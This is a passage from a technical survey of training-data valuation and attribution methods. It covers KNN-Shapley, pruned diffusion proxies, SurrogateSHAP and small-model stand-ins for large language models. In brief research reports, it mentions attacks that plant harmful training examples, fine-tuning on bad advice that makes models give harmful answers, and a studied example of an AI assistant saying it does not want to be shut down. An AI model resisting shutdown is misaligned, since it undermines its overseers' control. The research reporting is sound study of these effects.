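Wu and colleagues also prove that KNN-Shapley is "order-preserving", meaning that if one example has a higher value than another, adding it to a random data set raises the utility more on average. Leave-one-out values for the same classifier have this property only for pairs among the $K$ nearest neighbours. But utility here is the nearest-neighbour classifier's performance, so the theorem doesn't show that the same example would help a neural network more. With several test inputs, the theorem applies only if the two examples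 are in the same order for every input.

### Value inflation

A positive KNN-Shapley value doesn't guarantee that an example helps even the nearest-neighbour classifier. In *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) sorted 10,000 film-review sentences from SST-2 by value, divided them into 20 equal groups, and removed one group at a time to see whether the classifier improved. Removing the 1,452 examples with negative values raised accuracy from 72.7% to 81.6%. Another 4,548 examples had positive values but belonged to groups whose removal raised accuracy, and removing these as well brought it to 89.8%.

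Yang and colleagues attribute this inflation to very small subsets. The farthest training example affects a prediction only in subsets with fewer than $K$ other examples, yet it gets a value of $1/N$ if its label matches the test label. The recursion then adds this value to that of every nearer example.

Another part of the inflation comes from giving an empty training set a utility of 0, when random guessing among $C$ classes would be right $1/C$ of the time. The rise from 0 to chance level is split equally among the $N$ training examples, which adds $1/(CN)$ to each value, or 0.00005 on SST-2. This explains only part of the problem, because examples there were harmful up to a value of about 0.00014. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) defines a utility that better reflects the classifier's performance, and it detected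 mislabelled examples better on most data sets. With this utility, the cut-off for harmful examples on SST-2 fell to about 0.00008.

Calibrated KNN-Shapley, the correction by Yang and colleagues, runs ordinary KNN-Shapley on only the $2K$ examples nearest to each test input and gives all others a value of zero. In the original four-example case, the values change from 0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 to 1, 0, 0 and 0. This removes the distant examples' undeserved positive values, but also B's negative value. Across nine data sets, the average share of harmful examples with positive values fell from 56% to 10%.

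Yang and colleagues measured all of this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, then tested whether removing examples with negative values helps a small neural network, logistic regression and a support vector machine, on three data sets each. With ordinary KNN-Shapley, accuracy rose in six of the nine cases. In the worst case, the support vector machine's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 86.5%, so the examples that hurt the nearest-neighbour classifier must have included many that helped the support vector machine. With the calibrated values, accuracy rose in eight cases and fell by half a percentage point in the other.

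The calibrated values are therefore the better guide for cleaning data, but they may not be closer to a neural network's Shapley values. The network's values also give small subsets as much total weight as large ones, so they can be inflated too. If they are, removing the inflation only from the proxy's values could move them further from the network's.

### Distance cut-offs and weights

The variant in *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023) counts all neighbours within a fixed distance instead of the nearest $K$, which removes the need to sort. Values then depend on the embedding's scale as well as on how the examples rank by distance, and an isolated test input may have no neighbours. With the default threshold, Yang and colleagues got no meaningful values on CIFAR-10.

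Weighted versions give closer neighbours more votes, as many neural networks might in effect do. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Wang, Mittal and Jia, 2024) makes the exact calculation practical by rounding the weights and scoring only whether the predicted class is correct. The weighted values distinguished good data from bad better than unweighted ones did. On images of dogs and fish, however, Jia and colleagues found that weighted and unweighted values were close, because all the neighbours were far from the test image and had similar weights. Neither comparison used a neural network's own values as the reference.

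### Linear classifiers on embeddings

A linear classifier on embeddings avoids some of these limits. It uses all the training examples, including distant ones, and an image of a dog can help it recognise a fish by moving the boundary between the classes. Koh and Liang's network was a classifier of this kind, since they trained only its top layer. However, computing Shapley values again requires sampling and retraining, although each training run is short.

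In *Data Selection for Fine-tuning Large Language Models Using Transferred Shapley Values*, Schoch, Mishra and Ji (2023) use such a classifier to choose data for two language models, RoBERTa and its smaller relative DistilBERT. They take embeddings from the pretrained target model, reduce each to 32 numbers, and estimate Shapley values from many small samples of the data. They then remove the lowest-valued examples one by one and fine-tune the full language model on the examples that remain when the linear classifier performs best.

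The table shows the language models' accuracy on RTE, the sentence-implication task.

| Training data | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 78.8% | 61.8% |
| Selected with KNN-Shapley | 78.1% | 62.2% |
| Selected with the linear classifier, target's own embeddings | 80.1% | 65.2% |
| Selected with the linear classifier, the other model's embeddings | 76.2% | 62.3% |
| Selected with the linear classifier, GloVe word vectors | 76.7% | 63.2% |

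Schoch and colleagues got the best results on all three of their data sets with the target model's own embeddings, though on the two larger sets the gain over training on the full data was at most 0.7 points. When they used DistilBERT's embeddings to choose data for RoBERTa, accuracy on RTE was lower than with no selection. They suggest that some low-value examples, such as those with wrong labels, are bad for any model, while others harm only a particular model. Embeddings from another network could identify the first kind but miss the second, which would also fit Wu and colleagues' finding that the choice of embedding hardly matters for detecting wrong labels.

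These experiments measure the accuracy of the fine-tuned models. Schoch and colleagues don't compare the linear classifier's values with Shapley values from full fine-tuning, so how closely the two agree remains unknown.

One reason to expect a gap is that fine-tuning also changes the lower layers, and an example's influence may appear only there. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes attacks in which someone plants harmful training examples. Some are clearly visible in a network's final layer and others only in its first, even with the same architecture and data set. A linear classifier on the final embeddings could miss the second group entirely.

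## Do values survive pruning and shortened training?

Kernel and nearest-neighbour methods never train the target network on a subset of the data. Sparsified fine-tuning trains a pruned version of the network on a subset, for much less time than full training would take. Lin and colleagues designed it for diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, and for contributors who each supply many images.

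### How sparsified fine-tuning works

The method starts from a diffusion model trained on all the data.

1. Prune the model by deleting the weights closest to zero.
2. Fine-tune the pruned model on all the data, so that it generates good images again.
3. For each sampled subset of contributors, briefly fine-tune a copy of the pruned model on their data alone.
4. Generate images with the copy and measure the utility, such as image quality.
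5. Estimate Shapley values from the measured utilities.

The last step uses a regression method called KernelSHAP. It assigns each contributor $i$ a number $\beta_i$ and chooses these numbers to minimise

$$\sum_j \Big[\hat U(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S_j}\beta_i - \hat U(S_j)\Big]^2$$

while keeping their total equal to $\hat U(D) - \hat U(\emptyset)$. With enough subsets, the numbers approach the Shapley values, provided that very small and very large subsets come up often enough. With 20 contributors, a subset of one is about five times as likely as a subset of ten.

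Lin and colleagues tested three image generators, each trained on a different dataset. CIFAR-20 has 10,000 small images in 20 classes, and each class counts as a contributor because a different person checked its labels. The utility is the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier recognises a clear object in each generated image and the images cover many classes. For CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photos, the utility is diversity, measured by how evenly the generated faces spread over 20 clusters of similar faces. For ArtBench, a collection of Post-Impressionist paintings, a model of human taste scores 50 generated images, and the utility is the 90th percentile of those scores.

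| | CIFAR-20 | CelebA-HQ | ArtBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 20 classes | 50 celebrities | 258 artists |
| Training images | 10,000 | 895 | 5,000 |
| Parameters before pruning | 35.7 million | 274 million | 5.1 million |
| Parameters after pruning | 19.8 million | 70.9 million | 2.6 million |
| Fine-tuning steps per subset | 1,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Minutes per subset, full retraining | 98 | 240 | 197 |
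| Minutes per subset, sparsified fine-tuning | 18.3 | 22.9 | 10.5 |
| Speed-up | 5.3 times | 10.4 times | 18.6 times |

The reported minutes include the time spent generating the images. On eight graphics processors, the whole valuation took less than a day for each data set, while full retraining would take 4.3, 10.4 and 17.1 days.

The ArtBench generator is Stable Diffusion, a pretrained model that Lin and colleagues adapted to the paintings with LoRA. The parameter counts include only the small matrices that LoRA adds, and "full retraining" repeats only the adaptation. The values therefore don't measure anything Stable Diffusion learned from these artists in its original training.

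### What pruning adds

Most of the time saved comes from the shorter training. On CIFAR-20, training on a subset takes 4 minutes instead of 77, and generating the images takes 14 instead of 21. Fine-tuning without pruning would reduce the total from 98 minutes to 25. On ArtBench, pruning saves only about 12 seconds per subset.

On CIFAR-20, pruning also made the proxy more accurate. Lin and colleagues compared the proxy's images with those of models retrained on the same 100 subsets, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images are more alike. Pruning lowered the average FID from 43.1 to 25.5. It also raised the LDS of Shapley values estimated from 500 subsets, from 0.40 to 0.61.

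One possible reason is that a model fine-tuned on a subset has to forget the rest of the data, and a pruned model may retain less of it. Forgetting is clearly a problem for the unpruned model. Its leave-one-out values had an LDS of −0.66 in Lin and colleagues' tests, so they tended to predict the reverse of the true order. The pruned model's values scored 0.27, close to the 0.31 from real retraining. Two other ways of making a model forget, gradient ascent on the removed images and an update based on influence functions, badly damaged image quality. With pruning, their average distances from the retrained models were 186 and 101, respectively.

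### Scores against full retraining

The next table gives the LDS from Lin and colleagues' main results, on subsets with half the contributors. CLIP is a network trained on images and their captions, and CLIP similarity compares its embeddings of generated and training images. D-TRAK is a version of TRAK for diffusion models.

| Method | CIFAR-20 | CelebA-HQ | ArtBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, sparsified fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
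| Leave-one-out, full retraining | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| CLIP similarity, average | 0.06 | −0.32 | −0.07 |
| Pixel similarity, highest | −0.32 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| D-TRAK | 0.11 | −0.27 | 0.11 |
| Average taste score of the artist's own paintings | n/a | n/a | 0.25 |

Two of these figures are doubtful. The CLIP score of 0.06 on CIFAR-20 and its error margin are identical to those of a different method that compares gradients, and the appendix gives −0.21 instead. The appendix also lists the ArtBench score of 0.61 under fine-tuning without pruning, and gives 0.52 for both sparsified fine-tuning and full retraining. With the appendix figures, sparsified fine-tuning still beats all the baselines, but pruning would have made the values worse on ArtBench.

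The similarity methods and the TRAK variants do badly partly because they measure how much a training image resembles a generated image or affects the model's loss on it, while the utility here is a property of the whole collection of generated images. On CelebA-HQ, the faces most similar to the typical generated face probably come from the largest groups, and more of those faces would reduce diversity, which would explain the score of −0.32.

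Lin and colleagues also removed the 40% of contributors with the highest values and retrained the target model. When the values came from sparsified fine-tuning, the Inception Score on CIFAR-20 fell by 23%, compared with 17% for leave-one-out values and 15% for CLIP similarity. The differences were smaller on CelebA-HQ, where diversity fell by 7.8%, compared with 6.6% for pixel similarity, and on ArtBench, where the taste score fell by 1.9%, compared with 1.3% when they removed the artists whose own paintings scored highest.

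### Why the CelebA-HQ score is low

The proxy is not the main reason for the score of 0.26 on CelebA-HQ, because Shapley values from full retraining scored only 0.29 with the same number of subsets.

Diversity is hard to predict by adding up a fixed value for each celebrity. Suppose 90% of generated faces belong to one group and 10% to another, so that the entropy, which measures diversity here, is 0.33. If adding a celebrity from the smaller group changes the split to 80% and 20%, the entropy rises by 0.18. But if the groups were equal and adding the same celebrity changed the split to 40% and 60%, the entropy would fall by 0.02, so no single value for this celebrity fits both cases.

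Sampling error may also contribute, since 500 subsets must determine 50 values instead of 20. But the score from full retraining didn't rise steadily with more subsets. It was 0.19 with 100, 0.35 with 300 and 0.29 with 500.

Proxy error is more visible on smaller subsets. When the test subsets contained a quarter of the celebrities, full retraining scored 0.32 and sparsified fine-tuning only 0.10. The pruned model has already learned from all 50 celebrities, and 500 steps of fine-tuning may not be enough for it to forget most of them.

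### More subsets or better ones?

Full retraining gives better values than sparsified fine-tuning for the same number of subsets, but it takes much longer. The table shows both methods on CIFAR-20, with the time for the pruned runs given as the equivalent number of full retrainings.

| Subsets | LDS, full retraining | LDS, sparsified fine-tuning | Cost of sparsified fine-tuning, in full retrainings |
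|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 | −0.05 | 19 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 37 |
| 300 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 56 |
| 400 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 75 |
| 500 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 94 |

With enough computing time to retrain the target model about 100 times, the target's values score 0.49 and the pruned proxy's score 0.61. The proxy scores higher because about five times as many subsets can be evaluated in the same time, which reduces sampling error by more than the error the proxy adds. With time for 400 retrainings of the target, its values score 0.67. The proxy might also improve with that much time, but its score had already stopped rising between 400 and 500 subsets.

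The reported error margins understate the uncertainty in these scores. Lin and colleagues calculated the margins by testing the same values on three sets of new subsets, so the margins don't include the random variation from which subsets were used to compute the values. That variation probably explains why full retraining did worse with 200 subsets than with 100.

A simple model shows when a proxy is worth using. Suppose the sampling variance of a value is $v/T$ after $T$ evaluations, the proxy error is $p$, and the proxy is $k$ times as fast as the target. With time for $B$ retrainings, the expected squared error is $v/B$ for the target and $p^2 + v/(kB)$ for the proxy. The proxy is more accurate as long as

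$$B < \frac{v}{p^2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

If $v = 0.04$, $p = 0.015$ and $k = 5.3$, then with time for 100 retrainings of the target, the typical error is 0.020 for the target and 0.017 for the proxy. With time for 400, it is 0.010 for the target and 0.016 for the proxy. The errors are equal at about 144 retrainings. Making the proxy instantaneous would raise this break-even point only to 178, while halving $p$ would raise it to 577. Once a proxy is several times faster than the target, reducing $p$ therefore helps more than making the proxy even faster.

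With a very small budget, even the proxy may not cover enough subsets. In a test by Lu and colleagues with time for ten retrainings, sparsified fine-tuning could evaluate only about 85 subsets and scored below zero, as full retraining did. This fits its score of −0.05 with 100 subsets in the table above.

### SurrogateSHAP, a proxy without training

SurrogateSHAP, the training-free method of Lu and colleagues, prompts the full model with the names of the contributors in a subset. Let $p(x \mid i)$ be the distribution of images that the full model generates for contributor $i$'s prompts, and let $\pi_S(i)$ be $i$'s share of the training images in subset $S$. The proxy's utility is

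$$\hat U(S) = F\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \pi_S(i)\, p(x \mid i)\Big)$$

where $F$ is the chosen measure, such as image quality. Only the mixture of images changes from one subset to another. An artist therefore gets no credit for helping the generator learn to paint in another artist's style. An artist with three paintings is also scored, when alone in a subset, as if the generator could learn to paint from those three.

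Lu and colleagues prove a bound on the utility error by comparing images that the full model and a retrained model generate from the same prompt and initial noise. If the root-mean-square difference between the images' features is at most $\varepsilon$ for every prompt, and the utility changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between the two feature distributions, the utility error is at most $L\varepsilon$. By the general bound for Shapley values, each value is then off by at most $2L\varepsilon$. As with the pruned model, finding $\varepsilon$ for every subset would require retraining on every subset.

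They checked the proxy on 100 subsets of each data set. Fashion-Product, the hardest case, has 4,468 product photos from 100 brands. Its generator is FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter model that they adapted with LoRA. The two utilities are the diversity of the generated photos and image distance, which measures how different the generated photos look from the training photos. In the table, $R^2$ measures how closely the proxy's utilities follow those from retraining, and the LDS is again for half-size subsets. Both methods used the same number of subsets.

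| Data set and utility | $R^2$ of proxy utility | LDS, SurrogateSHAP | LDS, sparsified fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20, Inception Score | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-20, FID | 0.94 | 0.51 | −0.14 |
| ArtBench, average taste score | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Fashion-Product, diversity | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Fashion-Product, image distance | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.19 |

SurrogateSHAP did better in every row and was faster, taking 11 minutes per subset instead of 27 on CIFAR-20 and 35 instead of 54 on Fashion-Product. But the comparison doesn't isolate proxy quality, because SurrogateSHAP estimates Shapley values with decision trees, while sparsified fine-tuning uses KernelSHAP. When Lu and colleagues applied KernelSHAP to SurrogateSHAP's utilities, the scores were clearly lower. On Fashion-Product, the typical utility error was 27% of the range of utilities for SurrogateSHAP and 30% for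 sparsified fine-tuning, so the proxies were about equally accurate there. On CIFAR-20, the pruning also removed 71% of the parameters, compared with 45% in the original experiments.

The result also depends on the size of the test subsets. For image distance on Fashion-Product, SurrogateSHAP scored 0.43 on half-size subsets but only 0.17 on quarter-size and 0.18 on three-quarter-size subsets. For FID on CIFAR-20, leave-one-out values from real retraining outscored SurrogateSHAP on three-quarter-size subsets, 0.34 to 0.24.

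### Can values be useful when the utilities fit poorly?

Lu and colleagues argue that the values can be useful despite an $R^2$ of 0.15, because the errors follow a pattern. For image distance, the size of the utility error correlated at 0.82 to 0.90 with how much the retrained model's images differed from the full model's. The proxy is therefore accurate on subsets where retraining barely changes the images.

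That pattern helps predict where the proxy will fail, but it doesn't show that the values are right. The errors could depend mainly on a subset's size, which would leave the ranking largely intact, or on particular brands, which would distort it. The reported correlations are compatible with either case.

The LDS scores are also less surprising given the Spearman correlations between proxy and retrained utilities, which were 0.44 for image distance, 0.50 for diversity, 0.59 for the taste score and 0.94 for the Inception Score. The LDS was somewhat lower in each case. The comparison is rough because the subsets differ in size, but it suggests that the values predict the retrained utilities no better than the proxy's utilities do. Retraining noise may also have lowered both the LDS and the correlations.

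Removal tests on Fashion-Product gave mixed results. Removing the 5% of brands that SurrogateSHAP ranked highest for diversity reduced diversity by 16%, but removing the top 20% reduced it by only 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 7.4 points across five runs.

The method was more convincing in a medical example with only ten contributors, all hospitals. Lu and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion to the hospitals' skin images and found that the generated images linked melanoma to the patient's sex, with a correlation of 0.21 between the predictions of two classifiers. SurrogateSHAP identified one hospital as the main source of this link. Many of its images contained dark hair, which is more common in male patients and can resemble the pigmentation of melanoma. Retraining the generator without that hospital's images reduced the correlation almost to zero, while removing the hospital whose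 own records had the strongest link between sex and melanoma reduced it only to 0.11. These results confirm the choice of hospital to remove, but they don't test the values of the other nine.

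## Can a smaller model stand in for a larger one of the same design?

The proxies in the previous section start from the full model, so someone has to train that model first. Developers can train a smaller model of the same design before the large one exists and use it to choose the large model's data. The smaller model also starts from random weights, so if it is trained on a subset, the excluded examples have never influenced it. But a small model may not learn the same things as a large one from the same examples.

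### Losses of small and large language models

Khaddaj and colleagues compared language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters. The target was the 760-million-parameter model, the largest their academic budget allowed. They trained smaller models on proportionally less text, so the smallest proxy had 19 times fewer parameters than the target but took 370 times less compute to train.

They trained models of each size on ten data sets. Six were ordinary sources, such as Wikipedia, books and Markdown files. The other four were web text that algorithms had selected to be especially good, or in one case especially bad, for a particular task. For each of six test sets, they checked how well a straight line fitted the ten pairs of losses.

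| Test set | $R^2$, 57 million parameters (175 times less compute) | $R^2$, 37 million parameters (370 times less compute) |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.97 | Not given |
| The Pile (mixed text) | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

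Khaddaj and colleagues give no figure for TriviaQA with the smallest proxy, but they report a weaker correlation there too. The size of the other proxy is slightly uncertain, because an appendix describes it as having 82 million parameters and using 85 times less compute.

Ten data sets are too few to estimate $R^2$ precisely. If the losses are roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval for an $R^2$ of 0.65 runs from about 0.13 to 0.91, so the drop to 0.46 on SQuAD could be due to chance.

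The high values also depend on how different the data sets were. For example, a model trained on Markdown files will predict stories badly at any size. Suppose the target's losses have a standard deviation of 0.40 across the ten data sets. Even with an $R^2$ of 0.99, the losses would typically miss the fitted line by 0.04, so the proxy could easily misorder two data sets whose losses differ by 0.02. Rankings of such similar data sets can also depend on the learning rate.

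A proxy can be informative even if its accuracy is no better than guessing. On HellaSwag and COPA (a test about causes and effects), some small models had chance-level accuracy, yet their losses closely followed the target's. Loss can change even when accuracy does not. If better data raises a model's probability for the right answer from 0.10 to 0.20 while a wrong answer stays at 0.30, the model is still wrong, but its loss falls from 2.30 to 1.61. Loss is therefore usually a better utility than accuracy for a small proxy.

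Attribution often concerns a single output, and the two models agreed less reliably on single examples. The 57-million-parameter model's losses followed the target's on the great majority of HellaSwag examples, but much less consistently on SQuAD examples. Retraining noise probably explains part of the weaker agreement on single examples, since it mostly cancels when losses are averaged over a test set.

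In an image experiment, Khaddaj and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging eight networks per data set. They compared two versions of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, one with 64 times as many parameters as the other. On four randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ was 0.97 to 0.99. However, some of the changes to the training data were drastic, such as removing up to 75% of the images in the test image's class, which would make a network of any size perform worse.

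### Attribution values from narrower image classifiers

Two models can respond similarly to a change of dataset even if single examples affect them differently. To test this, Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK values on ResNet-18 networks that differed only in width, the number of channels in each layer. They trained eight networks per width using μP, which adjusts training to each width so that the same settings suit all of them. This avoided a mismatch in settings that could make proxies worse in practice.

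Khaddaj and colleagues calculated the LDS of every set of values with the widest network as the target. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photos, the widest network's own values scored 0.21, and the LDS fell only to 0.19 with the worst proxy. The widest network had 181 million parameters, about 750 times as many as the narrowest proxy's 242,000, a ratio they round to 1,000. On CIFAR-10, the LDS dropped sharply only for proxies more than 1,000 times smaller than the widest network.

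The values themselves changed much more. The next table gives their rank correlation with the widest network's values on CIFAR-10, averaged over test images.

| Width compared with ResNet-18 | Parameters | Times smaller than the widest network | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 179 million | 4 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 45 million | 16 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 11 million | 64 | 0.57 |
| 1/2 | 2.8 million | 255 | 0.46 |
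| 1/4 | 701,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 |
| 1/8 | 176,000 | 4,000 | 0.22 |
| 1/16 | 45,000 | 16,000 | 0.14 |

A proxy 1,000 times smaller than the target was about as useful as the target for predicting retrained outputs, but its values had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the target's. If the two sets of values are jointly normal, the proxy puts about 61% of pairs of training images in the same order as the target, compared with 50% for random guessing. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, the correlations with the widest network were lower, ranging from 0.55 down to 0.07.

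Khaddaj and colleagues don't report how well the values from two separate groups of eight networks of the same width agree, so these correlations mix the effect of size with noise, which may be considerable. Networks at each width in the table have about four times as many parameters as those at the next narrower width, yet the correlation between values from neighbouring widths was 0.70 at the wide end and only 0.26 at the narrow end. So the ratio of two models' sizes is not enough to predict how well their values agree.

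### What an LDS of 0.21 can hide

Khaddaj and colleagues point out that even the target's own values have a low LDS, 0.21. They attribute this to weak estimators and retraining noise, and warn that better estimators could change the trade-off between proxy size and quality.

A short calculation shows how little two similar low scores reveal about agreement. Suppose the target's outputs are exactly the sums of some true values. For random subsets of a fixed size, the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual outputs is then the same as the correlation between the estimated and true values. If the target's estimated values have a correlation of $a$ with the true ones, and the proxy's have a correlation of $b$, the correlation between the two sets of estimates can lie anywhere in the range

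$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With $a = 0.21$ and $b = 0.19$, the range is −0.92 to 1.00, which allows almost any level of agreement. If a better estimator gave $a = 0.90$ and $b = 0.88$, the range would be 0.58 to 1.00.

The comparison can still be informative if we also assume that TRAK's errors are unrelated to the target's true values and equally large at both sizes. The errors then shrink both scores by the same factor, so the ratio of the scores, 0.19/0.21 ≈ 0.90, estimates the correlation between the true values of the small and the large network. Retraining noise also cancels from this ratio.

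The assumption fails if TRAK mainly finds the influences that networks of every size share. For a photo of a great white shark, networks of three widths all ranked other great white sharks as the most helpful training images and tiger sharks as the most harmful. Such relationships are easy to find. If subtler influences depend more on size, a weak estimator would miss them and make the proxy look better than it is. Even the top images varied somewhat. For a photo of a goldfish, the most harmful images were clownfish at two widths and sea slugs at the third.

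### Choosing data with smaller language models

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested whether proxies can be used to choose training data for a language model. They used DsDm, which computes TRAK values for every text in a large pool, averages them over examples of the target task, and keeps the texts predicted to lower the loss most. The pool had 80 million texts, and the 760-million-parameter target model trained on about 7.5 million of them. They ran the selection separately for LAMBADA and SQuAD, with proxies of three sizes.

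The target model did better after training on texts chosen with any of the proxies than on texts chosen at random. Khaddaj and colleagues write that the improvement does not drop until the proxy uses only a quarter of the target's training compute. The table, based on their estimates, shows what the three sizes can be used for.

| Proxy | Reduction in training compute | Reduction in total compute, including attribution |
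|---|---|---|
| 760 million parameters | None | None |
| 350 million parameters | 4.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 125 million parameters | 34 times | 6.2 times |

The figure of 4 times must refer to the middle proxy. The experiment included no proxy between that one and the smallest, so it doesn't show where the benefit starts to shrink. It's also unclear from the wording whether the middle proxy was already slightly worse.

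The paper's introduction claims more broadly that proxies "orders-of-magnitude smaller" can be as effective as the target for both attribution and data selection. The selection experiment doesn't support this, because its smallest proxy had a sixth as many parameters as the target, and the paper reports that the benefit had already dropped at that size. The evidence for much smaller proxies comes from the image classifiers.

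Using a smaller proxy also saves less compute than the difference in training compute suggests, because DsDm needs a gradient for each of the 80 million texts. Khaddaj and colleagues averaged values over three models of each size. By their estimates, doing this with the smallest proxy takes as much compute as training the 760-million-parameter target about 19 times. A developer with that much compute could instead train the target itself on several candidate data sets. The method makes more sense for larger targets. For one with 8 billion parameters, the same attribution would take about 16% of the compute of one training run on the whole pool.

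All three proxies chose useful data, but their values hardly agreed with the target's. The rank correlation between the smallest proxy's values and the target's was 0.16 for LAMBADA and 0.05 for SQuAD. If the values are jointly normal, the top 9% of texts chosen by one model would include only 15% of the other's top 9% for LAMBADA and 11% for SQuAD, compared with 9% by chance. The real overlap could be larger if the models agree mainly about the most valuable texts.

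Very different selections can work if the pool contains many equally useful texts. For SQuAD, the examples of helpful texts for each model size included one in question-and-answer form: a transcript, a nature quiz and a local government advice column. Other samples had less in common. Proxies may therefore find the right kind of text but rank individual texts of that kind differently. Their values are good enough for choosing training data, but would be a poor basis for paying the texts' writers.

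### Influence in larger language models

The largest model in these experiments is smaller than the smallest in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), which used EK-FAC to estimate influences on models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In that study, the most influential texts changed markedly with model size.

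In one example, an AI assistant tells a user that it does not want to be shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential texts all shared short phrases with this response but had little to do with its meaning. One passage, about bishops in colonial America, contained the words "continued" or "existing" in an unrelated sense. For the largest model, the top texts included a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer asks why a crew member can't stay, and a story about a man trying to survive in a desert.

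The pattern was similar for other tasks:

| Response to explain | An influential text for 810 million parameters | An influential text for 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sum about a girl selling clips | Court document about clips in a lift | Worked calculation of average numbers of friends |
| Binary search program with its variables renamed A, B, C and D | Text repeating the letters A, B and C | Binary search program in another language |
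| Warning that a trade-off starts a "race to the bottom" | Comment on parody containing that phrase | Discussion of how to design an AI agent's goals |
| Statement that the Consumer Price Index measures inflation | Explanation of inflation and the index | Economics questions mentioning the index |

The last row is an exception because, for simple facts, influential texts often contained the needed information at every model size. A small proxy may therefore be more reliable for explaining where a model learned a fact than for explaining its reasoning.

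Grosse and colleagues also measured influence across languages. They took the ten most influential English texts for two English prompts and responses, translated the prompts and responses into Korean and Turkish, and estimated how much the same English texts influenced the translated versions. This influence was negligible for the smallest model and grew with model size. If an 810-million-parameter proxy determined payments for a multilingual 52-billion-parameter model, English-language writers would get almost no credit for the larger model's Korean answers.

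This evidence is mostly qualitative. Grosse and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate the pattern, searched only part of the training data, and left out the attention layers. They tested EK-FAC's accuracy on language models only at 810 million parameters, and against the PBRF, which describes a small change near the trained weights. Nobody retrained the 52-billion-parameter model without the science-fiction scene, so some of the change in influence with model size could come from the estimator. The assistant's responses also came from a model larger than 52 billion parameters, and Grosse and colleagues were unsure how far their conclusions applied to it because influence changed so much with size.

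Their results don't contradict those of Khaddaj and colleagues. Large differences between data sets can affect the average loss of small and large models alike, even if the models use different texts to produce a particular answer. The two studies also cover different sizes, so proxies could be reliable below a billion parameters and less so above that.

### Tests on newer models

To test the effect of scale, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with a larger network for the largest amounts. They then removed all the sentences they could find with a certain grammatical construction, retrained each model, and checked whether it still gave a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one.

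Removing sentences such as "There are few cars" lowered accuracy on that construction by 23 percentage points in the run with 68 million tokens, by 10 points in the run with 130 million, and by little in the larger runs. By contrast, removing sentences with words such as "anymore", which usually need a negation, lowered accuracy by 16 points in the smallest run and 32 in the largest. A small proxy would therefore overvalue sentences like "There are few cars" and undervalue those with words like "anymore".

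These are single runs, and the smallest model was already below chance on "anymore" and similar words. The filters also missed some sentences, which could matter more with more data. Still, the results don't depend on an influence estimate, and they suggest that scale can change the relative value of two groups of data.

Sindlinger and colleagues' influence estimates partly supported the trend towards abstraction. For sentences such as "the boy hurt himself", a larger share of the most influential texts contained words like "himself" when the models were trained on little data. Models trained on more data relied more on related sentences, such as "the boy hurt his knee". For the other three constructions, the corresponding share changed only modestly with scale.

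Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, 2026) provide the same-model comparison that the image experiments lack. They fine-tuned recent language models on thousands of examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education. This training also made the models give harmful answers on other subjects, and the researchers estimated how much each example contributed to those answers.

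Influence values correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 between runs of the same model with different random seeds. The rank correlation between different models, including different sizes and families, was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for the other two subjects. Random variation between runs is therefore too small to explain most of the disagreement between models.

To check the values, Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% of examples with the highest or the lowest influence and fine-tuned again, with 12 seeds for each experiment. For OLMo 3, which has 7 billion parameters, about 45% of answers were harmful after training on all the career advice. Removing the examples with the highest influence lowered this to about 40%, and removing those with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. The gap between these two rates was usually smaller when the values came from other models.

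Within the Qwen 2.5 family, values from the 1.5-billion-parameter model transferred best to the 3-billion model, and those from the 3-billion model transferred best to the 7-billion one. But a larger proxy wasn't always better. Values from the 14-billion model also transferred best to the 7-billion one, yet they produced only half the gap that the 7-billion model's own values did. The models were pretrained separately, so size may not be the only relevant difference.

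Transferred values can also work better than the target's own. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses influence rankings from OLMo2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, to choose which training examples to rewrite for three other models, some of them much larger. Rewriting sometimes had a weaker effect than it did with the target's own ranking, and sometimes a stronger one. The stronger effect suggests that the target's own ranking was also imperfect.

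The attribution method may matter as much as the size of the proxy. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and finds little agreement between different types of method, whatever the model's size. A proxy that works well with TRAK may therefore work less well with another method.

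## What happens when the architecture, starting weights or optimiser differ?

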